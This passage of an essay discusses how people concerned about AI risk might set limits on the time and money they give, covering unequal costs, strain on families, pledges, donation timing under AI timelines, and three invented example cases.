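The same ten hours a week can be a hobby for one person and a serious sacrifice for another. A single engineer with $200,000 in savings can take a year off and then find another job, while a care worker with two weeks' wages saved can't take a month. An American with diabetes may lose her health insurance if she resigns. A foreign engineer on a US work visa usually has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor after leaving a job, and an arrest could put the visa at risk. Someone with a chronic illness may have only 15 useful hours a week, so giving ten to a campaign would leave five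 for paid work and friends.

The British study found signs of this. Only 7% of the activists and volunteers had a household income below £20,000, compared with 21% of the other participants. The two groups came through different advertisements, so the gap may partly reflect who happened to reply. But people who weren't involved also said they lacked time and money, or didn't know anyone who took part. Thompson and colleagues suggest subsidising the costs. An AI campaign could do this cheaply by paying train fares, offering childcare at meetings and giving people tasks they can do from home.

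Sacrifice is therefore a poor measure of commitment. Callender may have more courage than a father of three who writes one letter a month, or he may just have fewer people depending on him.

### What partners and children pay

If a woman spends 150 hours a year at campaign meetings while her husband looks after the children, he gives 150 hours too, but the other campaigners won't acknowledge it. If she quits her job, he may have to take on extra shifts or put off a career change he wanted.

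The evidence on marriage is mostly old, but it suggests that activism strains marriages. Besides the higher divorce rate among Freedom Summer volunteers, one person in the Gulf War illness movement blamed activism for divorces among its members and told researchers that "the whole thing changes you". In interviews from the early 1970s, women who had married before they joined the Women's Liberation movement all wondered whether they would have married if they had joined first. Some also got their husbands to do a fairer share of the housework, so the strain did not always make the marriage worse for the wife.

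A husband can argue with his wife about her plans, agree to them or refuse. He can more easily accept a year on one salary if they have settled beforehand how much of their savings she may spend and when she will go back to work. Small children have no say, and their mother can't honestly tell them that she is away mainly for their sake, because her work makes each of them only very slightly safer.

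Few people think it wrong for parents to miss bedtimes for night shifts or promotions, although that work, unlike campaigning, usually brings the family more money. A mother who campaigns can start by giving up things her children will hardly notice, such as a new kitchen or her evenings watching television. Missing every weekend for a year is harder to justify to them, and a long hunger strike is harder still, because she could die.

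## Ways to set an amount of time and money

A mother who decides each evening whether to campaign or read to her children will make that decision hundreds of times a year. After a frightening news story she may promise more than she can give, and when she is tired she can easily find a reason to stay at home. Many people therefore choose in advance how much time and money to give. A fixed amount doesn't change with guilt or tiredness, and someone who can manage it this month can probably keep it up for years.

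A nonprofit manager who became severely anxious and then depressed because of stress at work has described how people get trapped when they have impossible goals and believe that missing them is unacceptable. Limits can prevent this. Anyone who tries to do as much as possible about a danger to the whole world will never run out of useful tasks. The manager therefore picks the most important tasks that fit into the available time and counts finishing those as success. Setting a limit is then part of setting priorities, because people can't tell from a ranked list alone when to stop working. He also books yoga, salsa or touch rugby after work, so that he has to cancel something if he wants to stay late.

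Everyone needs a limit, but a comfortable one can be an excuse for doing very little, such as writing one letter a year. If a person's limit matches what she was already doing, she has reason to be suspicious of it. She could test it by giving 50% more time and money for two months. If her sleep, savings and children are no worse off, the old limit was probably too low.

### A tenth of income

The best-known limit is a tenth of income. People who take the 10% Pledge run by the nonprofit Giving What We Can promise to give at least that much until they retire. They can give to whichever organisations they believe can do the most to help others, which can include AI safety groups. According to Giving What We Can's *The 10% Pledge*, 11,153 people from 118 countries have taken it. Only 22 have taken a stricter pledge to give away everything above an allowance they set. About 1,100 people took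 the 10% Pledge in 2025, and Giving What We Can's *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026) set a target of roughly 1,500 more in 2026.

The blogger Scott Alexander defended giving a tenth of income in a 2014 essay, *Nobody Is Perfect, Everything Is Commensurable*. He argued that people who are told they are bad unless they give everything will feel guilty and do nothing, but that many will give a tenth if told it is enough. The number is round, traditional and already in use, which makes it a Schelling point, an option people settle on because they expect others to settle on it too. He added that if everyone gave a tenth, charities would receive about $7 trillion a year, far more than it would take to end poverty.

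This is a good reason for a movement to recommend a single number. It is a weaker reason to think that someone who gives a tenth owes nothing more, because a belief can be useful without being true. A flat percentage is also a much heavier burden for a family living on $40,000 than for a single person earning $400,000. The $7 trillion argument doesn't apply to AI safety, where the main funders expect to give less than $2 billion this year and nobody would know how to spend trillions.

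Many pledgers also stop giving, or at least stop reporting it. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, found that 59% record a donation in their first year and about 30% do so after five years. Recording is optional, so the researchers surveyed pledgers who had recorded nothing for 2023. Nine in ten didn't reply. Of the 48 who did, 28 said they had given. The researchers then contacted 50 of those who hadn't replied, and the six who gave a figure all said zero. From this, Whitfield estimates that about 40% of pledgers gave to highly effective charities that year.

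Some of the rest may give later, since most of those who answered the follow-up either had too little income that year or still intended to donate. A newer summary, Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*, reports that people drop out faster than the organisation had thought, but that those who took a temporary pledge first are much more likely to stay. The temporary pledge may not be the reason they stay. Giving What We Can says that only about one in ten temporary pledges leads to the full pledge, so the people who go on to take it were probably unusually committed from the start.

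### Hours, trial periods and reserves

People with little money to spare may find it easier to set a number of hours. A tenth of a 40-hour week is four hours, enough for a weekly meeting and one of the projects Wiblin suggests for people with other jobs. A regular time, such as Tuesday evenings, is also much easier for a spouse to plan around than "whenever they need me". The weakness is that hours measure effort, not results. A volunteer could spend all four reading alarming posts about AI, so she should count only time spent on a task she can name. An hour is also worth more in some weeks than in others. If her state legislature votes on an AI bill in March, she may achieve more with 200 hours a year, spent mostly before the vote, than with four hours every week, though a yearly total makes the work easier to put off.

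When a trial period ends, the person has to choose again. Giving What We Can offers trial pledges of six months to five years, at whatever percentage the person chooses. One supporter of temporary pledges compares a pledge to a gym membership that people renew. The supporter rejects the common comparison between lifelong giving and marriage because spouses arrange their whole lives around each other, whereas no charity's plans depend on one small donor. Short trials suit AI risk particularly well because the forecasts change quickly. A busy volunteer may let the trial lapse without reviewing it, but she is more likely to review it if she has a goal to check, such as briefing two school boards by the end.

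Someone planning to change careers may want to save a reserve first. Suppose a teacher spends $3,500 a month and wants enough for a year of retraining, plus three months to find another teaching job if the change fails. She needs $52,500, which takes 35 months to save at $1,500 a month. If Christiano is right about the next three years, she will be ready just as they end. She could instead apply while still teaching and resign only when she has an offer. She might then need only a four-month reserve of $14,000, which she could save in less than ten months.

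People can also keep a low limit and exceed it only where they have unusual skill or access. Delaney recommends a similar division of labour in *What timelines to act on*. People at leading AI developers and in key government jobs should concentrate on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree about the dates. But people misjudge how unusual they are. A modest person may excuse herself too easily, and an ambitious one may quit her job to compete for a post that hundreds of others could fill. A job offer is better evidence than a person's opinion of herself. 80,000 Hours also gives free career advice, though its advisers want more people to work on AI risk.

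### Giving now or later

Lifelong pledges make most sense for problems like poverty, which will probably still need money in 20 years. A woman who earns $60,000 and gives a tenth of it for 35 years gives $210,000, but only $18,000 of that in the first three years. If what happens with AI depends on those years, more than nine-tenths of her money will come too late to affect it. She could give 20% for three years and about 9% after that and still give the same lifetime total. The drop-out figures are another reason to give early, since many people who plan to donate in ten years' time won't.

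Jeff Kaufman mostly ignores AI when he plans his home life, but he makes an exception for donations. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026), he writes that he and his wife had given half their income since 2014, then drew on their savings to give 81% in 2025. He reasons that extra savings will help them only if AI brings neither catastrophe nor abundance.

The couple have three children, but they could pay off their mortgage and still have about $1 million, and they receive $4,800 a month in rent. Their net worth rose 18% after inflation in the year they gave away 81% of their income. One reader with much smaller retirement savings said the post caused "slight anxiety". Most people could follow Kaufman's reasoning and arrive at a far lower percentage.

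Expecting superintelligence soon can also affect how much someone gives to other causes. In *Do short AI timelines demand short giving timelines*, a biologist who has taken the 10% Pledge and has no skills to offer AI safety considers giving more to global health now. This is because the biologist won't be alive to help anyone in 2040 if superintelligence goes horribly, and people won't need much help if it goes wonderfully.

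A donor can give early without betting everything on AGI coming soon. MacAskill and Taylor (2026), in *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, argue that people who think their efforts count for more if AGI comes soon have overlooked major considerations against that view. Dickens (2026), in *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines*, offers a simple way to divide a sum between possible dates. He assumes that money stops mattering once AI transforms the world, and that if he knew the date, he would give the same amount every year until then.

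Suppose a donor has $10,000 and thinks the date is equally likely to be two years away or ten.

1. She puts $5,000 towards the early date and gives $2,500 of it in each of the first two years.
2. She puts the other $5,000 towards the later date and gives $500 of it in each of the ten years.
3. Together this makes $3,000 a year for two years, then $500 a year for the next eight.

Using a full range of possible AGI dates with a median of seven years away, Dickens calculates a spending rate of about 20% in the first year and less each year after that. He advises recalculating before every gift. The answer depends heavily on the model. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes an earlier model of his, which gave a recommended spending rate of only 5% a year even if AGI was a decade away.

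Some people think very large donors should mostly wait. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the researchers Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss saving until AI is rapidly improving itself. By then, investments might have grown 10 to 100 times, and charities could use AI for work they can't hire enough people to do today. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* replies that other future donors already own AI shares, so their money will grow just as fast. A billion dollars might be half of all giving this year, but if it grew to ten billion, it could be 1% of a trillion-dollar total. MacAskill's draft suggested that a large donor might give 5% of their money before the end of 2029, while Manifund recommends 30–50%. Manifund has an interest in donors giving sooner, since it distributes donations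 and suggests its own programme as one place to send them.

Ordinary donors can mostly ignore this dispute, because MacAskill and Davidson agree that the case for waiting is much weaker for such donors. If a campaign group has $50,000 this year and will have $500,000 next year, a gift of $1,000 adds 2% to its funds this year but would add only 0.2% next year. Groups also need years to earn the trust of politicians and journalists. *We need unhobbled donors*, an essay on LessWrong, concludes that giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late.

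### A nurse, an engineer and a laboratory researcher

Three invented people can each work out their limits by asking what they could change, what they would have to give up, who depends on them and what they could undo.

| | Nurse | Software engineer | Researcher at an AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Earns $75,000, has $8,000 saved | Earns $200,000, has $200,000 saved | Earns $500,000, has $3 million in shares |
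| What they could change | Opinions at the hospital, perhaps a legislator's | Could fill a security job at a safety group, or donate | What her team builds and what outsiders know about it |
| What it would cost | Sleep, or time with her children | Pay, and perhaps his place in his profession | Pay, future shares and friendships at work |
| Who depends on them | Two children | His parents, to whom he sends $500 a month | A husband who is retraining |
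| Easy to undo | A monthly gift or a volunteer shift | A year's unpaid leave | A move to another team |
| Hard to undo | Debt, or years of missed evenings | A long break while AI takes over more programming | A public resignation |

Whether the nurse does more good by giving time or money depends on how much her work reduces the risk. If a full-time year of work cuts the risk by one in ten billion, 100 hours of her evenings would save about 0.04 lives on average. She could save as many by giving $200, which she could earn in one overtime shift, to a malaria charity that saves a life for $5,000. If a full-time year cuts the risk by one in ten million, the same 100 hours would save about 41 lives on average. Saving that many through the charity would take about $205,000, far more than she could earn in 100 hours of overtime.

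She doesn't know which estimate is closer to the truth, so she starts with three hours and $50 a month and plans a review in six months. If a campaign turns out to need someone who can tell legislators how hospitals use AI, she can do more. This limit is easy to defend if, as Igneski thinks, the duty to help strangers leaves people some choice about when to help and how much. Under Singer's stronger principle, or even if she may count her own interests ten times as much as a stranger's, she has a duty to give much more on either estimate, and on the lower one it should go to the malaria charity.

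The engineer spends $4,000 a month, including the money for his parents. He keeps $72,000, enough for 18 months, and decides to give away half of the remaining $128,000. Using Dickens's method with the same two dates, he gives $19,200 from savings in each of the first two years and $3,200 in each of the next eight. He also gives a tenth of his salary, which brings his first-year donations to about $39,000. He spends six hours a week applying for security jobs at safety groups. If he gets an offer, he will ask his employer for a year's leave, and if he has none by June, he will stop applying and keep donating.

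On the fair-share view, he could probably stop at the tenth of his salary. If Curran is right that small reductions in many people's risk shouldn't be added up to outweigh a patient's life, the $39,000 should go to people who are already ill. If people have a right to choose the main course of their lives, he is allowed to turn down the security job because he likes the one he has, but that right gives him much less reason to keep the money.

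The researcher's job matters more than what she does with her evenings. Suppose she makes models more capable, and each year of her work raises the risk by one in ten million, which kills 820 people on average. If she also volunteers for 150 hours a year, and each hour lowers the risk by as much as an hour of her job raises it, she saves about 62. So she first asks to move to the team that tests models for dangerous behaviour. She can reverse a move, but if she resigns she may never get her access back. She gives the company until the end of March and tells her husband that she will leave if it refuses.

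She also has to decide what to do with her shares. Fortune (2026) predicts that most newly rich AI employees will use donor-advised funds, accounts that let them take the tax deduction immediately and choose the charities later. A fund would give her time to think, but the money could sit there for years, so she sets a deadline for this too, of two years to give away at least half of whatever she puts in.

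If the duty not to endanger people comes before the duty to help them, she should stop her present work now rather than in March, even if her replacement would be more reckless. If only results matter, she could stay as long as she did enough good to outweigh the harm. That would be difficult with money alone. Even giving all $3 million to the malaria charity would save 600 people, fewer than one year of her work would kill on average.
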